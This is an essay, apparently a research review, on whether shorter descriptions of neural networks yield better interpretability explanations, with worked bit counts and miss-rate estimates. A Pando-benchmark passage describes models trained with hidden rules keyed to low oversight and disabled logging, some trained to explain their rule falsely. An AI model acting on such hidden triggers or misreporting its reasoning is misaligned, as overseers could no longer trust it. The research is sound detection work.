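| Three parts, with both answers using a shared one | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
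| Three parts, with only the animal answer using it | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The second layout uses 112 more bits for wiring than the first but 384 fewer for weights. The third removes one wire and eight weights that made no difference to the colour answer. It also separates the two decisions, so a reader can study either one alone.

Breaking a network into ever smaller parts eventually stops saving bits, because the connections between the parts take more bits to describe. Gauderis and colleagues also require the explanation of a part to contain enough detail to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. This rules out explanations that are short and true but empty, such as calling each part "a mathematical function".

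They prove that the shortest statement of the explanation is no longer than the two costs combined. Someone who has the parts, the wiring and a key that translates the parts into familiar terms can work out the explanation, so stating it takes no more bits than describing all three.

Lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. In the exact version of the theory, restructuring a network changes neither its function nor the way functions translate into the reader's terms, so the explanation of the whole network and its shortest statement stay the same. The only thing restructuring can reduce is the number of bits needed to reach that explanation from the parts, which still matters because the reader has to work through the parts.

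Under the parsimony criterion, restructuring an explanation lowers the sum of representation complexity and interpretation complexity, or leaves it unchanged, exactly when representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises. Compression can therefore make an explanation worse if it raises interpretation complexity by more than it lowers representation complexity.

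Suppose a network adds numbers on a clock. One description of it uses parts that respond to ranges of numbers, and a shorter one uses waves.

| Cost in bits | Ranges | Waves |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 200 | 300 |
| Parts | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| Representation complexity | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Interpretation complexity, reader who knows Fourier analysis | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Total for that reader | 6,000 | 4,700 |
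| Interpretation complexity, reader who doesn't | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Total for that reader | 6,000 | 7,500 |

The wave layout saves 1,500 bits of representation. It gives the better explanation for the first reader, who needs only 200 more bits to interpret it, but the worse one for the second reader, who needs 3,000 more.

The second reader might still want to learn about waves. Of the 3,000 extra bits, 2,800 are a lesson in what the first reader already knows, and the second reader needs it only once. If several networks work the same way, the wave layout saves 1,300 bits on each of them after that lesson, so it is shorter overall for three or more networks.

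A similar problem arises when each weight component combines several circuits. Naming the active component takes fewer bits, but the reader has to know all of its functions and work out which one it is performing.

### Whether compression leads to understanding

Gauderis and colleagues say that research has mostly reduced representation complexity, because changing a network's structure is easier than measuring what people find clear. They say this strategy is guaranteed to meet the parsimony criterion if a layout with a shorter code is never harder to interpret than one with a longer code. Any compression then reduces representation complexity without making the network harder to interpret.

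To get such a code, they suggest giving shorter codewords to layouts that people can probably understand, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones. They acknowledge that the code they used for the animal classifier doesn't have this property.

The guarantee is valid, but it assumes the link between compression and understanding that researchers want to establish. Designing the code requires knowing in advance which layouts people find easier, and researchers who knew that could choose the easiest layout directly. The condition is also stricter than the criterion needs. In the example above, the reader who knows Fourier analysis is better off with waves even though they are slightly harder to interpret, but a code that makes the wave layout shorter violates the condition.

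Gauderis and colleagues say that people who doubt such a code can adopt it as a hope instead of a belief. If the hope is wrong, the code is only longer than necessary. That limits the loss in bits, but a short explanation can still be unclear to a reader.

Only experiments can show whether any usable code has the property, even roughly. Gauderis and colleagues cite methods in which compression gave interpretable results, but they run no test of their own. Mencattini and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that shorter and more accurate descriptions usually had clearer features, which gives the idea some support. But a language model judged the clarity, and they measured length by the number of active features, not in bits.

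A direct test would take one network and several descriptions of it that are equally accurate but differ in length. Each person would study one description, then predict what the network does on new inputs or after an ablation. If people with shorter descriptions consistently predicted better or learned faster, the code would be a reasonable guide. Ten descriptions give 45 pairs. A single reversed pair would break the strict guarantee, but a code that ordered 40 of the 45 correctly could still be useful.

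Gauderis and colleagues also want to show that the wiring will stay manageable. They cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. Such a function breaks down into parts with only a few inputs each, and the number of parts grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

The theorem is too general to help a human reader. A forward pass of the 67-million-weight model consists of about 134 million multiplications and additions with two inputs each, so it already has a decomposition of the required kind, even if nobody has explained the model. Since the theorem covers all efficiently computable functions, it can't be used to distinguish networks that people can understand from those they can't.

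### Explanatory optimism

The hope that compression will help people rests on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided the intelligence belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything important" with "most important behaviour". The principle assumes that people have as much time as they need, along with notes, memory aids and good explanations.

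The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter for a model's behaviour but which no translation or effort could make understandable to a person. A concept that is only unfamiliar is not alien. For example, the waves in the network that learned modular addition surprised researchers, who then came to understand them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They consider the weak form necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, and say that researchers should reconsider what they work on if someone makes a convincing case against it. Gauderis and colleagues motivate compression with the weak form, but their theorems don't depend on it.

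Three things make the principle hard to test. First, people may fail to grasp a concept because it was explained poorly, not because of the concept itself. Second, the complexity class is not yet defined, so a defender could dismiss any counterexample as outside the class. Third, "most" depends on the measure. One explanation of the small language model recovered 96% of the loss but only 8% of the pretraining compute, so someone who fully understood that explanation might have understood most of the model or very little of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognize a related problem. They extend Vaintrob's point about scales of precision by adding that anyone who claims to have interpreted a network must also name the metric that defines precision.

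The strongest evidence against the weak form would be a plateau in how well people can learn to understand a network. Researchers could choose a measure in advance, such as the share of ablations whose effects a trained person predicts correctly, and then keep improving the explanations, tools and training. If the score stopped rising well below half for different teams and methods, the weak form would look doubtful for that network. Only about 10–15% of the weights in sparse models have a passing description, but this is not evidence of such a plateau, because the figure comes from an automatic search that didn't test what a person could learn.

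### Simplicity among other virtues

A short, readable description can still be a bad explanation. *Evaluating Explanations*, the companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, opens with two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and reached apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. The paper proposes an Explanatory Virtues Framework for choosing between such explanations. The framework lists about a dozen qualities, including simplicity, drawn from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science.

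The framework distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things mentioned in an explanation, the explanation's description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. The animal classifier is simplest by the first measure when laid out as a single matrix, since that layout has only one part, but it also has the longest description of the three layouts.

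Several of the other virtues can conflict with simplicity:

- Accuracy means giving the observed data a high probability. Correcting an explanation's errors usually makes it longer, which is the trade-off that the curves of size against loss display.
- Precision means making predictions that rule out many outcomes. "Heads comes up somewhere between never and always" is very short and never wrong, while "heads comes up one time in five" takes 10 bits and could be false.
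- Completeness, a standard for circuits, requires the circuit and the full network to respond alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. A complete circuit has to include backup parts that do nothing in an ordinary run, so it is larger.
- Unification means connecting many observations through one account, and lawfulness means appealing to general principles. Either can lengthen the explanation of a single network and shorten the explanations of several taken together, as learning about waves did for the second reader.

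Shortening an explanation can increase or reduce its fruitfulness, which is its success on data not used to form it. Replacing a lookup table for the training inputs with a rule makes the explanation both shorter and more fruitful. But an explanation may have to be longer to include the conditions that keep it correct on unusual inputs.

One virtue in the framework turns out to be description length in another form. The physicist David Deutsch argues that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that one can't easily adjust them to fit whatever happens. The framework makes this exact by calling an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit increases

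log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

With the sign reversed, this is the length of a two-part code. An explanation is therefore hard to vary if no small edit improves it by the standard of minimum description length. This is a strict test. Stating the coin's bias in 10 bits is easy to vary, because the coarser 5-bit value gives a shorter total message.

The framework treats its virtues as signs that an explanation is true. Simplicity is a weak sign of truth when researchers search for it directly. For example, Drori's pruning procedure found small circuits that produced the right pronouns through a mechanism the full model did not use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, but leave researchers to weigh them against each other according to their purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model may accept a cruder explanation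 than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

### A reader with limited computing power

Description length assumes a receiver with unlimited computing power, and a human reader is very far from that. At one operation per second, a person would need more than four years to perform the 134 million operations that the small language model performs on a single token. The network and its text are therefore a short description of the trace only for a reader who can run the network.

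Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, include such a limit in the measure of information itself. They consider only programs that assign a probability to a dataset X, and can generate samples like it, within a fixed number of steps T. Among these they choose the program P that minimizes

length of P + expected value of log2(1/P(X)).

This is the two-part code again, with slow programs excluded. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with this much computing power can find. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A string that repeats 01 has low entropy and low epiplexity.

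The effect of computing power is clearest for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. Suppose a generator takes 5,000 bits to write down and turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can find the seed by trying all 2^256 possibilities, so describing the output takes about 5,256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for observers whose running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. To these observers, the same string is about a million bits of noise. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist. Nobody has proved this, but modern cryptography relies on it.

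### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They measure a network's description length from its training process instead of counting its stored weights.

Their simpler method uses the regret of a prequential code, which is the number of extra bits the sender transmits while the network is still learning. On a plot of the training loss, the regret is the area between the curve and its final level. The estimate is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long period of training.

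This method is partly heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result need not be an upper bound on anything. A more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on text that a teacher network generates. At each step, the sender transmits only enough information to select the teacher's text given what the student already predicts, which takes roughly the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. The sum over all steps is the length of an explicit code for the student. The rigorous method is usually 2 to 10 times slower, and its estimates are typically several times smaller than those of the simpler method, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

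With either method, Finzi and colleagues then vary the size of the network and the amount of training to find the shortest total description that fits the computing budget. When they did this for web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels.

### Structure that appears or disappears with more computation

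Several of the experiments use cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so a rule takes only 8 bits to state. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
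|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

These estimates are for language models trained in a particular way, and here they differ from the values the formal definition would give. An ordinary program can apply rule 30 for 48 steps with only 3,072 cell updates. Any observer with time to do that can predict the output exactly from the starting row, so both quantities should be close to zero. The models found no structure because they didn't learn to carry out the steps.

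In another experiment, the models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. With enough training, their loss fell to the number of hidden bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation this took grew exponentially with that number. This growth is consistent with a strategy of following every possible starting row (1,024 of them if ten cells are hidden) and dropping those that conflict with the output so far. A model with less computing power can't do this, so it can predict less of the same data. The program that generated the data never had to infer anything, so the stronger model had learned a procedure that the program didn't contain.

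More computing power can also make the structure simpler. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row of rule 54 directly with models that could work through the intermediate rows. As the computing budget grew, the direct models' total descriptions got shorter and their epiplexity rose, probably because they learned more of the moving patterns that rule 54 produces and what happens when they collide. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these models had found the short rule and applied it. Finzi and colleagues think this is unusual and that more computation will normally reveal more structure in natural data.

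A longer explanation can be better than the shortest one for a reader with little computing power. A catalogue of patterns and collisions is more useful than the 8-bit rule to someone who can't simulate rule 54, even though the catalogue takes more bits and predicts less exactly. Describing a language model in terms of features or circuits may likewise be useful because it gives shortcuts to people who can't follow 134 million operations.

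Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as a better model of human readers than ordinary description length, but Finzi and colleagues apply it to datasets and trained networks, not to explanations that people read. A limit on steps also leaves out what the reader already knows, which is the other factor in the clock example. Two readers who calculate equally fast can need very different amounts of explanation if only one of them knows what a Fourier transform is.

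## Can a failure to find a short explanation show that none exists?

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced 24 matrices of a small language model with weight components. The matrices take 453 million bits, and all the components in use take between 245 and 613 million. Despite that length, the explanations that keep only the important components recover 8–27% of the pretraining compute. The model may have irreducible complexity, but these results do not establish that it does. Irreducible complexity means that no explanation much shorter than the network or its computation exists at the accuracy required.

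The reasoning goes like this:

1. The best available methods produce only long explanations of this network.
2. If a short explanation existed, these methods would probably have found it.
3. So there is probably no short explanation.

Researchers can check the first premise by measurement, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second, which is about explanations that nobody has seen.

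### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The length of any known explanation is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. If the shortest known explanation of a network takes 400 million bits, the shortest possible one could still take only 4,000. Showing that nothing shorter exists requires a lower bound that holds for every possible explanation, including those nobody has thought of.

When any computer program counts as a description, we can't prove a lower bound on description length that is large enough to be useful. Suppose a program searches all possible proofs from a fixed set of axioms, stops at the first proof that some string has a Kolmogorov complexity above a billion bits, and prints that string. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number one billion. These fit easily within a million bits, since a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code.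 If the axioms prove only true statements, the program can never find such a proof, because it would then print a string that no program under a billion bits can print. The axioms therefore can't prove that any string has a complexity above a billion bits.

This is Chaitin's theorem, and the same reasoning works for any threshold well above a million bits. The weights of the small language model take 1.07 billion bits. Almost no string of that length has a description even 20 bits shorter, yet nobody can prove, for any particular string, that no program a thousandth of its size prints it.

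The theorem applies to unrestricted programs, but in a more limited vocabulary one can sometimes test every shorter description. A network with 10,000 nodes has about 50 million pairs of nodes, and a computer that takes a millisecond per pair can test them all in 14 hours. If none reaches the target loss, no two-node circuit exists. Testing every set of three would take about five years. The circuits Drori found for choosing pronouns have ten nodes, and there are about 3 × 10^33 sets of that size, too many for any computer to test. Such a search also rules out only circuits made of whole nodes, with everything else ablated in one particular way.

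### Networks full of random data

Lower bounds on description length are easier to prove when researchers know what a network has stored. Suppose a network has memorised the results of n fair coin tosses. Anyone with a description of the network can read the results from it, so a short description of the network would also be a short description of the results. The results almost certainly have no description much shorter than n bits, so the network doesn't either.

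In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how large n can get. They trained GPT-style transformers on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence takes a known number of bits to send, and fewer with the trained model's help. The difference is how much the model has memorised about that sequence. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

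One of their models memorised 25.1 million bits. Its 6.86 million weights take up 110 million bits at 16 bits each, so any description that preserves what the model memorised must be at least 23% as long as the raw weights. This bound applies to the whole description, so the part that explains how the model looks up a stored sequence could still be short, with a long list of sequences attached.

Later measurements gave lower figures in other settings. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested small transformers trained to memorise random labels.

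| Set-up | Bits memorised per weight | Share of a 16-bit weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style transformers, random tokens | 3.51 | 22% |
| Adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, random tokens | 2.00 | 12.5% |
| Small transformers, random labels | 0.78 | 5% |

All of these are lower bounds on capacity, because longer training or a different dataset might have given a higher reading. In the adapter experiments, the largest dataset gave a reading of zero on several models, so someone who tried only that dataset might have concluded that the adapter had no capacity. For one of these models, training had cut the length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, so the adapter was learning something about random tokens in general. But the measure only counts a training sequence once its length falls below 704 bits, and none fell that far in the time allowed.

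The figures also don't transfer to a language model trained on ordinary text. At 3.5 bits per weight, the small model of 67 million weights could memorise about 235 million bits. Its 52 billion training tokens take up about 200 billion bits even when the trained model is used to compress them, so it could have memorised about 0.1% of them. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceed a model's capacity, it memorises less of individual texts and learns general patterns instead. Nobody knows how short a description of those patterns could be. The random-data networks can still serve as controls, because any short, complete explanation that a method gives for one of them must be wrong.

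### Short descriptions that explain nothing

Even for the control group, the bound may not hold, because it assumes truly random data. Researchers usually produce "random" data with a pseudorandom generator, so a million bits of it may have a description of only a few thousand bits. If the generator is secure, no method that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish a network that memorised this output from one that memorised a million coin tosses, so a failure to compress the data is no evidence about which network one has. A measure that limits the reader's computation, such as epiplexity, treats both kinds of data as random, which seems right for a human reader.

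Similarly, the training code, the data and the random seed determine every weight in a network, provided the training is exactly repeatable. For a network that learned addition modulo 97, a one-line rule generates the data, so this whole recipe might take 100,000 bits, while the network's 50,000 weights take 800,000 bits. For the small language model, the recipe includes the training text and is about 190 times as long as the weights, so it is short only for a receiver who already has the text.

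Even a short training recipe doesn't explain how the finished network works, so the claim that a network has no short explanation must specify which descriptions count. If every program counts, the claim is false for many networks trained on simple tasks. For the rest, Chaitin's theorem implies that no one can prove the claim for any length large enough to matter.

The opposite confusion arises when the task is simple but the network isn't. A network that has memorised half the table for addition modulo 97 works by lookup. The rule "add the numbers and keep the remainder" matches its outputs on the memorised examples, but misdescribes how it computes them and fails to predict its outputs on the rest of the table. Researchers who found no short mechanism in this network would be right that it has none. The existence of a short solution to a task therefore shows very little about whether a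 particular network uses it.

### The size of a full manual

Some researchers also think there are good reasons, before looking at any results, to expect irreducible complexity, meaning that a full explanation would be about as large as the network. For a ten-terabyte model, that means a ten-terabyte manual, or around ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Relying on concepts readers already have might cut this by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books, since the manual could use the word "giraffe" without explaining it.

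The likely reasoning is that training puts every weight to use. If far fewer weights could do the same work, a long training run would put the rest to other use. This seems more plausible for a model trained on a large share of the internet than for one that only does modular addition.

But the size of the file overstates the information in it. If 3.5 bits per weight is close to the true capacity, a ten-terabyte model with 16-bit weights holds about 2.2 terabytes. Estimates of how much human concepts would shorten the explanation also vary, and a more optimistic guess is a factor of up to 1,000. At about one bit per parameter, the manual for a model with a trillion parameters would then be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. A person who read a page every two minutes, eight hours a day, would finish in a little over two years, so a team of people could get through it.

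Defenders of ambitious interpretability mostly accept the estimate but dispute what follows from it. Some reply that AI systems could write and read the manual. The sceptics find this plausible and ask only that people stop implying the manual will be small in absolute terms. Perhaps nobody would need to write the whole manual if a system could produce the relevant pages when someone asked a question.

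The other reply is that the required accuracy depends on the purpose. Explaining the 0.0001% of the network that carries out deception might be enough to detect it. In a ten-terabyte model, that is ten megabytes, or about ten books. This would help a lot if researchers knew in advance which part to read, but finding it may require understanding much of the rest.

One of the sceptics put the chance of full success at about 5% before AI greatly speeds up the research, but also said there was no clear reason to think it impossible. This position is sensible because the size argument is a reason to think at the outset that a short explanation is unlikely, but it doesn't establish a lower bound on the explanation's length or make the failure of existing methods any more informative.

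### Nonexistent or not yet found

Gauderis and colleagues come close to treating failure as informative in itself. They recommend a code in which a layout with a shorter description is never harder to interpret. They write that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, "the absence of a successful compressive refinement indicates exactly this". A compressive refinement restructures the network to shorten its description without changing its function.

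The claim is correct if "absence" means that no shorter layout exists. With such a code, any layout that is easier to interpret also has a shorter description, so no easier layout exists either. But "absence" can also mean that nobody has found a shorter layout, and this is all a researcher ever observes. The condition at the start of the paper's sentence doesn't help, because the researcher is trying to find out whether a simpler interpretation exists.

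A search can often fail even when short explanations exist. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs on the pronoun task, 77 found a small circuit that reached the target loss and 23 did not. Someone who ran the procedure only once would have had a 23% chance of finding no such circuit.

### From miss rates to odds

The second premise can be tested once it is quantified. Let m be the miss rate, the fraction of networks with a short explanation in which the methods fail to find one. Assume for now that the methods never report a short explanation where none exists. A failure then multiplies the odds of irreducible complexity by 1/m.

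Suppose that, before any search, a short explanation is as likely to exist as not. A failed search then raises the probability that none exists to 56% if the methods miss 80% of short explanations, and to 91% if they miss 10%.

| Probability of irreducible complexity before the search | After failure, m = 80% | After failure, m = 50% | After failure, m = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 53% |
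| 50% | 56% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 99% |

If a search misses 80% of the short explanations that exist, its failure to find one changes people's beliefs only slightly. Anyone who already accepts the size-of-network argument will still say that irreducible complexity is very likely, but because of that argument rather than the failed search.

The result also depends on the assumption about false reports. Pruning found small circuits for Drori's nonsense task, which no model had learned. If methods report a short explanation for 30% of the networks that have none, and miss 80% of the short explanations that exist, then failure is slightly more common among networks that have a short explanation (80%) than among those that don't (70%). A failure then lowers the probability of irreducible complexity from 50% to 47%. Networks that have memorised random data are a natural choice for measuring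 the rate of false reports.

Trying more methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the probability that no short explanation exists starts at 50%, and five methods each miss 80% of short explanations, independently of each other. All five then miss the same one 33% of the time, so five failures raise the probability that none exists to 75%. If the methods all miss the same explanations, the first failure raises it to 56% and the other four don't change it.

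Methods that share an objective are likely to miss the same explanations. In one thought experiment, an image generator turns the request "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and draws the animal from those numbers alone. Fifty variables therefore describe the drawing half of the network well. An SAE trained on many animals, however, can activate fewer features by having one for each animal. At 7 bits per strength, the fifty variables take 350 bits per image, while one entry from a list of 1,000 animals, including its strength, takes about 17. The SAE's dictionary would then grow with every new animal, and other methods that reward having few active parts might have the same problem. If no current method can find 30% of short explanations, then someone who starts at even odds that no short explanation exists can't become more than 77% confident of it,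 however many attempts fail.

### Tests with a known rule

The direct way to estimate how often methods miss a short mechanism is to plant one in a network and see whether they recover it. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, produces networks for this purpose. Researchers can also train a short rule into an existing model, as Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues did in *Pando*, using 720 versions of a language model with about two billion parameters.

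Each version learned to answer yes or no using a hidden decision tree, which tests one to four conditions on an input with ten fields. In one scenario, the model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some versions also learned to explain their rule truthfully, and some learned to give a false explanation. The researchers gave a second language model ten inputs with the first model's answers, plus the output of one interpretability tool on those inputs, and asked it to write down the rule. A third model applied the written rule to the other 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for versions not trained to explain themselves.

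| Information besides the ten answers | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions | 4 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| SAE features | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 |
| Relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |

Gradients measure how much a small change in each field would affect the answer, and relevance patching is a related way of scoring the fields. Since 40–60% of the answers are yes, always guessing the more common answer would score 50–60%. For rules with four questions, no method does much better than such guessing.

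These rules are very short. A rule with four questions takes under 110 bits to describe, in a model of two billion parameters. About 8 bits specify which fields the rule uses, 9 specify the order of the questions, up to 16 specify the answers at the ends of the branches, and 75 specify the thresholds, at 5 bits each. Ten yes-or-no answers contain at most 10 bits, so they could not have determined the rule alone. The tools had access to the network and could have supplied the remaining information, but mostly did not supply it.

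We can estimate a miss rate very roughly by assuming that a tool either reveals a rule completely or adds nothing. On that assumption, among the rules that the answers alone had left unknown, relevance patching revealed about 40% of those with two questions, 18% of those with three and 8% of those with four. With the 92% miss rate for four-question rules, a failed search would raise the probability that no short explanation exists from 50% to only 52%.

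I would be wrong to call this the miss rate for mechanistic explanations, though.

The test measures how well someone can predict a model's answers from ten inputs. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models store their rules as decision trees. A model might carry out a 110-bit rule in a messy way that has no short description, and then a tool that found no short mechanism would be correct.

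A search for a short explanation can stall even when one exists. Zhong and colleagues also set up an automated research loop, which ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours and found only modest improvements over gradients. Progress had nearly stopped, although a short rule existed by construction. Their analysis suggests this happened because the output of most tools depended mainly on which field they were examining and its value, and much less on whether the field affected the decision. Knowing what form the rule took helped more than the access that SAE features and circuit tracing had to the network. Those tools averaged 74.9% and 73.3%, while a simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree, and never looked inside the model, averaged 77.1%.

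### Why planted networks may mislead

Zhong and colleagues regard their setting as favourable, so they think methods that struggle there are unlikely to do better on real models. Compiled networks are probably favourable too, because a compiler can give every variable its own direction and leave out the noise that training produces. A method might therefore recover nearly every planted program and still miss most of the short mechanisms in trained networks.

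People also plant the kinds of mechanism they can already write down, and they design their methods with the same kinds in mind. No planted test contains the short explanations that matter most for the second premise, which are those that would surprise everyone, as the waves in modular addition did. Knowing the answer also lets researchers tune a method towards it, which they can't do on a network that nobody understands. The method of Braun and colleagues, for example, recovered the mechanisms of toy networks after extensive tuning.

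Suppose a method misses 10% of planted mechanisms, and we think its miss rate on trained networks is equally likely to be 10% or 80%, which averages to 45%. If we start with a 50% probability that no short explanation exists, a failure to find one raises it to 69%. If we assumed the 10% miss rate also held for trained networks, the failure would raise it to 91%.

A rule trained into an existing model could also be harder to find than one the model learned from the start, because the training may make small adjustments spread over many weights. A test that uses planted rules can therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, how well a search method finds rules learned from the start.

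### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can also learn about the miss rate without planting anything, for example by tracking one fixed model as methods improve. If the shortest explanation found at a given accuracy shrinks from 400 million bits to 200 million and then to 90 million, the earlier methods clearly missed something, and the latest one may have too. If it stays near 400 million while researchers try very different ideas, the second premise gains some support. The *Pando* result is a reason not to rely on a plateau among similar tools.

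Work on modular addition shows that a plateau in the search for a shorter explanation can end suddenly. Once researchers saw that the neurons in one part of the network approximate the area under a curve, they could verify that part with far less computation. A better search using the old description would not have led them to this insight.

Comparing two unrelated methods can give an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one method finds 100 mechanisms in a network, another finds 80, and 40 of these are found by both. The second method found 40% of the first method's mechanisms, so if the two are independent, its 80 are about 40% of a total of 200, and the first method missed half. The estimate is too low if both methods are better at finding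 the same easy mechanisms, which seems likely. It also requires a rule for deciding when two methods have found the same mechanism.

How explanation length grows with model size tells us more about whether larger networks need longer explanations than about how often a search misses a short one. If explanations at a fixed accuracy grew in proportion to the number of weights, that would fit the view that each new weight adds something new to explain, while much slower growth would count against it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that, in networks with mostly zero weights, larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and circuit size. Explanations therefore don't have to grow with model size, at least for networks trained to be simple.

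However, an explanation can get longer as a model grows just because of the unit of description. Doubling a transformer's width roughly quadruples the number of weights and doubles how many numbers each rank-one component contains, from 3,840 to 7,680 for an MLP matrix of the small language model. An explanation made of these components would then be twice as long even if the wider model used exactly the same mechanisms.
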